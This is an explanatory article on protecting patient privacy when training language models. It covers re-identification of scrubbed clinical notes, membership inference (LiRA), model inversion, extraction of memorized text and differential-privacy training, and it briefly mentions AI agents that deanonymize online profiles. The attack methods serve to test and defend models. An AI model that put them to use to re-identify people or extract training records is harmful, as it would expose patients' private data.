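# Protecting privacy in machine learning training and deployment

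## What must be kept private, and from whom

Machine learning makes software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. When the examples contain information about people, such as medical notes, photographs or messages, making the software or using it later can reveal facts about those people to someone who has no right to know them. Privacy protection in machine learning covers the methods for preventing such disclosure and the tests of whether those methods work.

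*Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a survey for people who build AI systems, lists privacy alongside requirements such as robustness and fairness, and defines it as protection against unauthorized use of data that can directly or indirectly identify a person or household. Whether a use is authorized depends on who is using the data. For example, a patient's doctor may be allowed to read a note that a cloud company's technician may not. The definition also covers notes that don't name the patient, if they can identify the patient indirectly.

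They then assign methods to the stages of a system's life:

- **Data preparation:** anonymization, which removes or alters identifying details, and differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a computation's results.
- **Algorithm design:** secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute something together and learn only the agreed result, and federated learning, in which the data stay with their holders, who send only model updates.
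- **Deployment:** trusted execution environments, areas of a computer that the hardware shields from the machine's own operator.

The scheme slightly oversimplifies DP's place. The standard DP training algorithm adds noise while fitting the model, so DP belongs to the second stage at least as much as to the first.

### Three hospitals and one model

Li and colleagues give a medical example of this requirement. A hospital usually has data only from local residents, and this may not be enough to train a good model, so it wants to train one jointly with other hospitals without exchanging private information. Suppose three hospitals do this. Together they hold 300,000 clinical notes, five from each of 60,000 patients, and they want a model that predicts the next word of a note from the words before it. Each note is one record, the basic item of training data.

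The model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training starts from more or less arbitrary parameters and repeats one step many times. The program takes a batch of notes and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the words that actually came next. It then computes the gradient, the direction and size of the parameter change that the batch calls for, and moves the parameters accordingly:

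θ_new = θ_old − η·g

Here θ is the parameters, g is the gradient and η is the step size. We use a minus sign because, by convention, g points towards higher loss. The hospitals judge the model's utility, meaning how well it does its job, by its loss or accuracy on notes they kept out of training.

A gradient is computed from the notes in the batch, so anyone who obtains it has information about those notes. The finished parameters are the starting values plus the sum of all the training steps, so every note influences them, usually by a tiny amount but sometimes by more.

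The hospitals also have to decide what they are protecting. The privacy unit is what a guarantee covers, such as one record, one document, or everything from one person. If all five of a patient's notes mention HIV, a promise that no single note has much influence on the model protects that patient only weakly, since the other four contain the same fact. The sensible unit for the hospitals is the patient. Li and colleagues' definition goes further by including households, and a note about an inherited disease also tells a reader something about the patient's children.

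### Who might learn something

Four kinds of observer matter in this example.

The other hospitals are partners in the project, entitled to the finished model but not to each other's notes. Someone must also run the coordinating server, which collects and combines the hospitals' contributions. The cloud operator owns the machines that server runs on. If doctors later use the model on the cloud operator's machines too, the text they type in is also at risk. Finally, the users of the finished model may be a few hundred clinicians, or anybody if the hospitals publish it.

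How much a user can learn depends on the form of access. A user with access only to outputs sends in text and gets back text, perhaps with probabilities, and the hospitals can limit or log the requests. A user who has the parameters can run the model privately as often as they like and compute its loss and gradients on any text. If each hospital installs its own copy, all three partners have this stronger access, so they are the users who can learn the most.

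Li and colleagues describe two assumptions that security proofs commonly make about how observers behave. A semi-honest party follows the agreed protocol but tries to infer other parties' data from whatever it handles. A malicious party may do anything. A proof that assumes semi-honest parties gives no assurance against malicious ones. The semi-honest assumption seems reasonable for three hospitals bound by a contract, but not for a server that a criminal has broken into.

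### Exposure during computation, leakage through the result

Patients' data can reach these observers through exposure or leakage. Exposure happens when someone sees the data, or something computed from them, during training or use. Leakage happens when the finished model reveals the data to people who never saw the computation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit make the same distinction in a joint series of posts, calling protection against exposure "input privacy" and protection against leakage "output privacy". NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* covers input privacy, and the Unit's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) covers output privacy.

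Hiding data during a computation doesn't prevent the result from revealing it, as an example much simpler than training shows. Suppose the three hospitals want to know only their total number of patients with some rare disease, and they use a flawless cryptographic protocol that reveals nothing else. The total is one. If two of the hospitals tell each other that they have no such patient, they can infer that the third has one, even though the protocol revealed only what all three had agreed to share.

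A trained model can reveal far more than a single count. If the hospitals train it under perfect secure computation, they get essentially the same parameters as if they had pooled their notes, so a user can extract the same information from it. Training with DP limits what the finished model reveals, but whoever runs the training program still handles the raw notes unless the hospitals add the noise before sending anything out. The organizers of a joint US–UK challenge on the prize platform HeroX therefore asked entrants to combine input and output privacy techniques.

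The table below shows whether each method, used alone, protects the notes from each observer. It includes secure aggregation, which lets a server see the sum of many updates but no single update, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. The course notes *Privacy in machine learning* describe both.

| Method | Other hospitals, during training | Operator of the coordinating server | Cloud operator | Users of the finished model |
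|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names and other identifiers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Federated learning | Partly: they get the shared model, not the notes | Partly: each hospital's updates are visible | Partly: same view as the server it hosts | No |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Partly: as above | Mostly: only the sum is visible | Mostly: only the sum is visible | No |
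| Secure multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trusted execution environment | Yes, if the hardware holds | Yes, if the hardware holds | Yes, if the hardware holds | No |
| DP training on pooled notes | No | No | No | Yes, up to a stated limit |

The first column applies only until training ends. After that the other hospitals are users, and the last column applies to them.

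### Why removing names is not enough

The top row of the table would be by far the simplest solution if it worked, because it would hardly matter who saw truly anonymous notes. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets hospitals share records for research once they have de-identified them. Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* describes the two ways to do this. Either an expert certifies the data, or the hospital uses the "safe harbor" and removes 18 types of identifying information, such as names and addresses.

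Even removing identifying details is unreliable. The hospitals would need software to process 300,000 notes, and software that works in one hospital can fail in another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a neural network that was trained on one collection of notes and found 39% of the names in another, where simple dictionary-based tools found 97%.

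Even ordinary facts can identify people when combined. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in supposedly anonymous data using only his ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Facts like these, which are harmless individually but often unique in combination, are called quasi-identifiers.

Li and colleagues support the point by reporting that 15 demographic attributes were enough to make 99% of participants unique. The original study, *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019), gives a slightly different figure of 99.98%. This is a statistical model's estimate for the population of Massachusetts, not a count of participants, and the abstract extends it to Americans in general.

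The estimate works as follows. From a sample of records, Rocher and colleagues' model learns how common each attribute is and how the attributes go together. This yields p, the probability that a randomly chosen person has one particular combination. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else shares that combination is

ξ = (1 − p)^(n−1)

A match can be right even when the combination is not unique, because an attacker who finds three people with identical attributes and picks one at random is right a third of the time. Averaging over the possible number of lookalikes gives the chance that a match is correct:

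κ = [1 − (1 − p)^n] / (n·p)

For Governor Weld, the model gives ξ = 0.58, which corresponds to about 0.54 other people in the state expected to share his attributes, and to κ = 0.77. Sweeney's match therefore had a 77% chance of being correct given the information used. If the data had also included Weld's number of children, five, the chance would have been 99.8%.

Rocher and colleagues show that an attacker can calculate how likely an apparent match is to be the wrong person, even from a 1% sample of the population. Across 210 test populations, when their model put the chance that a person was unique above 95%, it was wrong in under 7% of cases on average. This matters to the hospitals because it weakens a common defence, that a data holder's records cover only some of the population and so an apparent match may be somebody else.

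Still, the 99.98% figure does not carry over directly to clinical notes. It applies to an attacker who knows all 15 attributes exactly and has them in a neat table, and the safe harbor removes some of the most revealing ones, such as the full date of birth. Identification also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives an example of a technique that correctly identifies 99% of people among 100 candidates and 80% among 1,000. The paper's formula forecasts that it would identify only 21% among 10,000.

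There is more direct evidence for notes. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a standard tool to remove the identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. They then trained a small language model to predict the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, plus the year and month of the note, from the remaining text. They looked up these predictions in a patient database and picked at random among the people who matched. At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate of an attacker who always guesses the most common category.

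For 60,000 patients, 0.34% would be about 200 people, but this is only a rough guide. The attack assumes that the attacker already has the complete patient database, which a hospital insider might have but an outsider would not. The rate also depends on how many patients are in the pool. Each patient has more lookalikes in a larger pool, which is a reason to distrust Jiang and colleagues' extrapolation to more than 800,000 people across urban America. The rate could also be too low, because their language model had 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and their attacker used no outside information such as social media.

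More capable attackers exist. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes AI agents that start from an anonymous online profile and search the web to identify its owner. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reviews an attack that identified 9 of 33 scientists in an anonymized set of interviews. Most patients leave a shorter public trail than scientists, so this result doesn't predict how many could be identified from hospital notes, but it suggests that the New York figure is not an upper limit.

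Better scrubbing software will probably not close the gap. Jiang and colleagues measured how well a model could predict which borough a patient lived in, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 82.8 on the original notes and 78.4 on the scrubbed ones, so removing the identifiers lowered the score by only 4.4 points. Given only the diagnosis, it still scored 58.6. The hospitals cannot delete the diagnosis because it is much of what they want the model to learn from. Removing names is worth doing, but the notes can still indirectly identify a person, so the requirement still applies to them.

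### What the survey leaves out

Li and colleagues' scheme is much stronger on exposure than on leakage. Their main text does not explain membership inference (deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data) or model inversion (reconstructing training data or the typical features of a person from a trained model). They note in one sentence near the end that some large pre-trained models have output training text containing private details such as addresses, and they mention the leaking of faces from training data in an appendix. They define differential privacy and list its uses but do not measure how much it reduces utility, although they discuss the accuracy that developers lose when they make models more robust or easier to explain.

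Three hospitals could therefore follow every stage of the scheme, scrubbing the notes, training by federated learning and running the model on protected hardware, and still not know whether the model will output a patient's note to a stranger. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a later survey by Wang and Luan (2026), puts this danger in a separate category. It sorts attacks by their source and target, each of which can be either data or a model. Its "model to data" category contains membership inference, model inversion and extraction, which means getting a model to output a training record it has memorized. The survey discusses computing on encrypted data elsewhere, as a defence of the data themselves. All three "model to data" attacks can start from the finished model alone, so hiding the computation does not stop them.

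## Testing what a trained model reveals about its training data

The hospitals can try all three "model to data" attacks on their own model before anyone else does.

### Membership inference as a guessing game

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A referee trains a model on records drawn at random from a source, then flips a coin. The referee picks a record from the training set if the coin lands heads, or a fresh record from the same source if it lands tails. The attacker, who can query the model and collect other records from the source, receives the chosen record and must guess whether it came from the training set.

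The attacker already has the record, so the harm from winning depends on what the people in the training set have in common. If the hospitals had trained only on notes from HIV clinics, learning that someone's note was in the set would reveal the diagnosis. With an ordinary mix of patients, membership reveals little more than where someone was treated. The game is still a useful test, because a model that behaves the same way with or without a note in its training data can't reveal much that is specific to that note.

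The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on a record is low, since training lowers the loss on the training data. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier, and it was right 60% of the time. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members. Some images are easy enough to get a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on them. The same must be true of clinical notes, since any decent model will give a low loss to a routine note that says the patient is well.

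Their likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) corrects for this by working out what loss to expect on each particular record:

1. Choose a note, x, and train many reference models on random selections of similar notes, with x in about half of the selections.
2. Compute each reference model's loss on x. This gives one group of losses from models trained with x and another from models trained without it.
3. Fit a normal (bell-shaped) curve to each group, which requires only a mean and a variance.
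4. Compute s, the loss of the hospitals' model on x, and divide the height of the first curve at s by the height of the second: Λ(x) = p_in(s) / p_out(s).
5. Guess "member" if Λ(x) exceeds a threshold, chosen to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Suppose the losses average 2.8 with the note and 3.0 without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the hospitals' model has a loss of 2.75. That loss is e³, or about 20, times as likely if the note was in the training data than if it wasn't. If the curves are accurate, no other test based on the loss catches more members at the same rate of false alarms. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA caught about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at very low rates of false alarms.

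### Why false alarms matter

If members are rare, a note with a ratio of 20 can still be unlikely to be a member. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 candidate notes, of which 1,000 were in the training data. A note with a ratio of 20 then has about a 17% chance of being a member. An attack that flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members would flag 100 members and 990 non-members, so only about 9% of the flagged notes would be members. If the attacker could cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and still flag 10% of members, about half of the flagged notes would be members.

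Carlini and colleagues distrust overall accuracy and instead measure the share of training-set members an attack identifies at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same accuracy, but the second is practically useless. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the simple loss attack identified no members.

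### Results on language models

LiRA takes a lot of computation because it requires so many reference models, and for years nobody had tried it on sizeable language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

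After one pass over the training data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 for a model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for one with 85 million. The AUC showed no consistent trend with model size when larger models were also trained on more text, but larger models were more vulnerable when the amount of text was held fixed.

Repeating training data had a clearer effect. The attack on a model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. For another model, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. However, the second pass did not noticeably increase the share of members identified at very low false-positive rates, so a higher AUC does not necessarily mean that an attacker can reliably identify more members.

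I would not expect the hospitals to get the reassuring single-pass results.

If each note has about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the hospitals have 150 million tokens in all. Hayes and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. At that ratio, the hospitals' model would have only 7.5 million parameters. They are more likely to fine-tune a large existing model, meaning continue its training on their notes, probably for several passes.

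In *AI Safety*, Savine (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on medical reports of drug side effects. The texts the model predicted best tended to be the ones it had memorized most. Memorization also increased as Savine let fine-tuning adjust more parameters, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

The choice of non-members can make an attack look much better than it is. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, attacked a 12-billion-parameter model using Wikipedia articles. Their best attack had an AUC of 0.579 when members and non-members came from the same period, and 0.796 when the non-members were written more than three years after the members. Newer articles contain new names and terms, which raise the loss whether or not the article was in the training data, so the attack was partly separating articles by date.

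The hospitals would make this mistake if they compared old training notes with notes written this year, which mention new drugs and use new templates. They should instead set aside a random sample of patients before training. If they set aside single notes, a "non-member" note might repeat whole paragraphs from the same patient's other four notes. They should likewise train each reference model on all five of a patient's notes or none of them, to match the privacy unit.

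### Partial defences and the most exposed records

Several defences make membership inference harder, but none guarantees protection. Removing duplicates from the training data made the attacks that Duan and colleagues tried less successful. Reducing overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training data than on new data, also helps. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracks LiRA's success, so the hospitals could monitor this ratio with little computation and without running an attack.

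They could also give users coarser outputs, such as text without probabilities, which makes the loss harder to compute. This doesn't protect against the three partners, who have the parameters. It may not stop outsiders either, because some defences that disturb the loss stop the standard attacks but not other ones (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024, *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*).

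Their main criticism is that the standard tests average over everyone in the dataset, which can hide the exposure of a few people. They describe an absurd "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. It passes the standard tests, and passes more easily as the dataset grows. If ten of the hospitals' 60,000 patients were completely exposed, the average would barely change.

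Real models show the same pattern. When Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA on image classifiers with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it identified about 4% of members overall but 99.9% among the most exposed records. They then retested five published defences with attacks adapted to each one, using "canaries", records made to resemble the most exposed ones. These tests revealed about ten times as much leakage as the earlier kind. The hospitals could do something similar by inventing a few hundred notes about patients with very unusual histories, training on a random half of them, and checking whether LiRA can identify which half.

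### Model inversion

Membership inference requires a candidate record, whereas model inversion can start without one. Consider a face recognition model that outputs a probability for each person it covers. Training holds the photographs fixed and adjusts the parameters. Inversion holds the parameters fixed and adjusts an image, x, until the model strongly assigns it to a chosen person, y:

x_new = x_old − η·∂L(f(x), y)/∂x

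Here f(x) is the model's output, L is the loss for the label y, and η is again the step size.

This search often ends in an image that looks like noise. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of ten reconstruction attacks, shows noise-like images that a classifier assigns to the intended category with over 90% confidence. Newer attacks therefore search only among realistic images. The attacker trains a generative model, G, on public photographs, so that it turns a list of random numbers, z, into a plausible face. The attacker then looks for the z that minimizes L(f(G(z)), y). G acts as a prior on what faces look like. It also makes the results easy to overrate, because much of the detail in a lifelike reconstruction may come from the public photographs rather than from the classifier's training data.

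Recovering someone's typical appearance is much easier than recovering an actual training photograph. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, attacked models trained on about 51,000 photographs of 1,000 people. For one model, a separate classifier identified 97.67% of the faces reconstructed by a leading attack as the right person. Yet most training photographs went unmatched, even though a photograph only had to be the nearest one to some reconstruction to count as a match. Wen and colleagues found no exact reconstruction with any of their ten attacks, and the share of training images matched fell as the training set grew.

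How much a typical example reveals depends on the categories. If a category is one person's face, a typical example identifies that person, but Li, Bai and colleagues note that a typical example of a disease reveals only public knowledge about it. The hospitals' model predicts words and has no category for each patient, so this form of inversion is probably not their main worry.

*Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences for vulnerable models, such as adding noise to their internal features. These defences tend to make the models less accurate. Keeping a model's parameters secret is not enough, because some attacks need only its outputs.

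### Memorized text

For a model that writes text, the more direct danger is that it will output a patient's note. The usual test is to take 100 consecutive tokens from a training record, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with the other 50. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most probable next token, and only an exact match counts.

A more informative version computes the probability of the true continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

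p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a passage as extractable if p is at least 0.001. This threshold is stricter than it looks because it requires an average (geometric mean) probability of about 0.87 per token. In one of the paper's examples, a passage from *The Great Gatsby* has p = 0.1431, so the model would produce it about once in seven attempts, but the simplest version of the test misses it.

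Larger models memorize more. In the same study, the number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 4,324 for the 70-billion-parameter one. These counts include continuations that differ from the original by up to five token edits. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models.

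A model is also more likely to memorize a passage that is repeated in its training data, because each copy pushes the parameters towards the same words. This is a problem for hospitals, where doctors often copy text from one note to the next. Removing exact duplicates misses paragraphs that someone copied and then slightly edited, and it doesn't stop the model from memorizing a striking passage that appears only once.

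A model can also produce a training passage without having memorized it. Many clinical notes end by advising the patient to return if symptoms get worse, and a good model could complete that sentence for a hospital whose notes were not in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that a claim of memorization requires running the same test on similar text from outside the training data, as a control. They tried this on a 32-billion-parameter model, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 later ones.

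| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Ordinary predictability could explain about a quarter of the apparent memorization at 10 tokens, but very little at 50 tokens. The controls were newer than the training passages, the same problem Duan and colleagues identified, although the time gap was much smaller. The hospitals can avoid this problem by using the patients they set aside at random as controls.

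To test one passage, they would compare its probability with those of N control passages:

p-value = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 controls scores as high as the tested passage, the p-value is 0.001. Flagging passages only at that level limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.1% for each passage. If the hospitals tested one passage from each of 300,000 notes, they should expect up to about 300 false alarms even if the model had memorized nothing.

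A model can memorize text that an attacker could not realistically extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found evidence that a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book was in passages that each had at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts.

The hospitals could filter personal data out of the notes before training, but scrubbing software misses some names, and the remaining facts can still identify people. They could also block any output that exactly matches a training note, but this filter can miss near-copies even when no one is trying to evade it. For the largest Llama 2 model, 1,289 of the extractable *Gatsby* passages could appear only with small changes, such as different spacing around a dash. The filter would also miss a paraphrase that reveals the same diagnosis, and anyone with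 the parameters can run the model without the filter.

### What a failed attack shows

If the hospitals try all of this and recover nothing, they have learned only that these attacks, with this access and these prompts, failed on the records they tested. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues stress that a passage that fails their test may still be memorized, since another prompt might make the model produce it.

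Success at one attack also doesn't show that others would succeed. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly classified as members, of which 713 really were, and could not extract any of those 713 with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They conclude that membership inference and extraction pick up different signals. They tested only one model, with 140 million parameters and a single pass over its data, and there was hardly anything to extract from it, so I would be cautious about applying their conclusion to a large fine-tuned model.

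A strong attack's failure is still better evidence of privacy than a weak attack's, and a test on canaries is better evidence than an average over training examples. But only a mathematical guarantee such as DP limits what future attacks can reveal.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Both assessments must take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

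The Board sets no numerical threshold and leaves authorities to judge each case, partly on the developer's documented tests against attacks such as membership inference, model inversion and extraction. Its standard applies to every person in the training data, so good average results would not be enough. The EU's Court of Justice later ruled, in September 2025, that coded data can be personal for one holder but not for another who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. Whether a model is anonymous may therefore also depend on who holds it. If the hospitals' model is not anonymous, data protection law still applies to the model itself, including any decision to share or publish it.

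## Training with differential privacy and what it costs

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so its guarantee doesn't depend on which attack someone tries. Let A be a procedure that uses some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one privacy unit, such as one patient's notes. A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

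Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including one patient's notes can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times what it would be without them, plus a small allowance δ. If ε and δ were both zero, the notes would make no difference, and the model could not learn anything from them.

### From the inequality to a limit on attacks

Let S contain every model that would lead an attacker to answer "member" for a given patient. If the patient was in the training data, the probability of S is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If not, it is the false-positive rate (FPR). The definition then gives

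TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Applying the same inequality to the models that lead the attacker to answer "non-member" gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − FPR − δ)

With a negligible δ, the two limits cap the share of members that an attacker can detect:

| ε | Cap at 0.1% false positives | Cap at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4% |
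| 4 | 5.5% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These caps hold even if the attacker has the model's parameters, unlimited computing power and every other patient's notes. At ε = 8, the guarantee alone does not rule out an almost perfect attack. Real attacks are usually much less successful than the cap allows, so a model with ε = 8 may still be fairly private, but the evidence for that has to come from testing the model.

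The allowance δ needs to be tiny. A procedure that publishes the whole file of one patient chosen at random from n satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n. For 60,000 patients, 1/n is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, so the common choice of δ = 10⁻⁵ is only slightly smaller. The Gaussian noise in the standard training algorithm doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, but a smaller δ would still be wise.

DP does not stop people from drawing general conclusions. If a model learns from thousands of patients that a drug often causes a rash, a reader can guess that a particular patient on the drug had one. The guess would be just as accurate if the hospitals had left that patient's notes out.

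### How DP-SGD works

In ordinary training, nothing limits how far one unusual record can move the parameters. DP-SGD, the standard DP training algorithm, adds a limit and then hides what remains under noise:

1. Sample a batch by including each record independently with the same small probability.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each record separately.
3. Clip each gradient, which means scaling it down to a fixed length C if it is longer than that.
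4. Average the clipped gradients and add random Gaussian noise to every component.
5. Update the parameters with the noisy average.
6. After the last step, compute the total privacy budget from the amount of noise, the sampling probability and the number of steps.

Steps 3 and 4 together give

g̃ = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²I)]

where B is the expected batch size and σ is the noise multiplier. Clipping makes the guarantee possible, because a fixed amount of noise can hide a record only if the record's contribution has a maximum size. Random sampling also helps, since an observer doesn't know which steps used the record.

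The simplest accounting adds the budgets of separate computations, so ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each use ε = 1 in total. Training can take 100,000 steps, and software called a privacy accountant computes a much tighter bound on the total than addition does. Trial runs on the same notes also use up budget. If the hospitals also publish exact statistics from those notes, the guarantee does not cover what the statistics reveal.

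The noise is much easier to tolerate in large batches. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a Google language model with a billion parameters that they trained from scratch with DP. Their noise multiplier was 0.614 and their expected batch size was 517,989. With a clipping length of 1, the noise vector has a length of about

(0.614 / 517,989) × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.04

The average of the clipped gradients can have a length of up to 1, so it can easily exceed the noise. With a batch of 1,000 and the same multiplier, the noise would have a length of about 19. Training can still work when the noise is somewhat larger than the average gradient, because the noise points in a new random direction at each step while the gradients partly agree. A smaller batch also uses each record less often, which permits a lower multiplier, but not nearly low enough to offset the added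 noise.

Another remedy is to train fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes an existing model and trains only small added matrices. If the matrices had 5 million parameters, the noise in a batch of 1,000 would have a length of about 1.4.

### One note or one patient

Suppose the hospitals want to protect whole patients but train with ε = 2 per note. Removing a patient's five notes one at a time applies the inequality five times, which gives ε = 10 for the patient. The allowance grows faster:

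δ_patient = δ · (1 + e² + e⁴ + e⁶ + e⁸) ≈ 3,447 · δ

A δ of 10⁻⁵ per note becomes 0.03 per patient, and ε = 10 puts almost no limit on membership inference.

The hospitals can avoid this by treating a patient's five notes as one record, with one gradient and one clipping step. The ε = 2 guarantee then covers the whole patient. However, a batch with the same number of notes contains a fifth as many records, so the averaged gradient has five times as much noise.

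VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units, and a document could appear up to seven times in the training mix. If a document appears seven times and fits into one sequence each time, the bound for all seven copies is ε = 14 with a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The guarantee is therefore very weak for that document, and even weaker for a person whose address appears on hundreds of web pages.

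The draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (NIST, 2023; final version by Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) explains how to judge such claims. It recommends treating all of one person's data as the default unit of protection, and suggests that the choice of unit often matters more than ε. It describes ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. Many organizations have used values between 1 and 20, but experiments show that the higher values in this range do not always give meaningful privacy.

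Readers also need to know δ to compare two values of ε. In one of NIST's examples, the same guarantee can appear as ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. The first looks stronger only because its δ is much larger.

### More computation for a smaller model

Ordinary training never computes separate gradients for the records in a batch, because one matrix multiplication produces their sum. DP-SGD, however, needs the length of each record's gradient. For a billion-parameter model, each gradient contains a billion numbers, which the program must either store or compute twice. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, report a slowdown of 10 to 30 times per pass over the data.

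Better software can remove most of this slowdown. *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined gradient computation and clipping into a single GPU operation. It trained a 13-billion-parameter model at 90% of the normal speed, although it clipped each layer's gradient separately instead of the whole gradient.

The need for more data is harder to avoid. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They used the results to predict the best model size, batch size and number of steps for a given budget. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best DP model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without DP. The computation saved by using a smaller model goes into larger batches and more steps. For ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is 1,000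 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with the usual rule of thumb of 20. VaultGemma's settings imply a ratio of about 53,000.

Extra computation eventually stops helping. With 100 million people in the dataset and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit beyond about 10²⁰ operations, enough to train a model with 114 million parameters. Larger batches reduce the noise at first, but they also use each person's data more often, so privacy accounting requires a higher noise multiplier. Past that point, only more people or a larger ε would help much.

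McKenna and colleagues cite a rough formula for the batch size at which the benefit of larger batches starts to fade, N·√(ε/T), where N is the number of people and T the number of steps. For 60,000 patients, ε = 2 and 1,000 steps, this comes to about 2,700 patients. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally takes data from a billion people, with ε of about 10, so the hospitals have no prospect of training a good language model from scratch this way. They left fine-tuning for later work, so their optimal sizes may not apply to it.

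### What private models fail to learn

VaultGemma shows how much DP pre-training reduces a model's utility. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size that Google trained without DP, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
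| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The largest relative loss by far is on TriviaQA, probably because DP-SGD limits what the model learns from any few records, whether they contain private details or rare facts. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may also come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe.

In return, VaultGemma appears to memorize much less. Sinha and colleagues ran the 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages and found no exact or approximate copies, while every non-private Gemma model they tested produced some.

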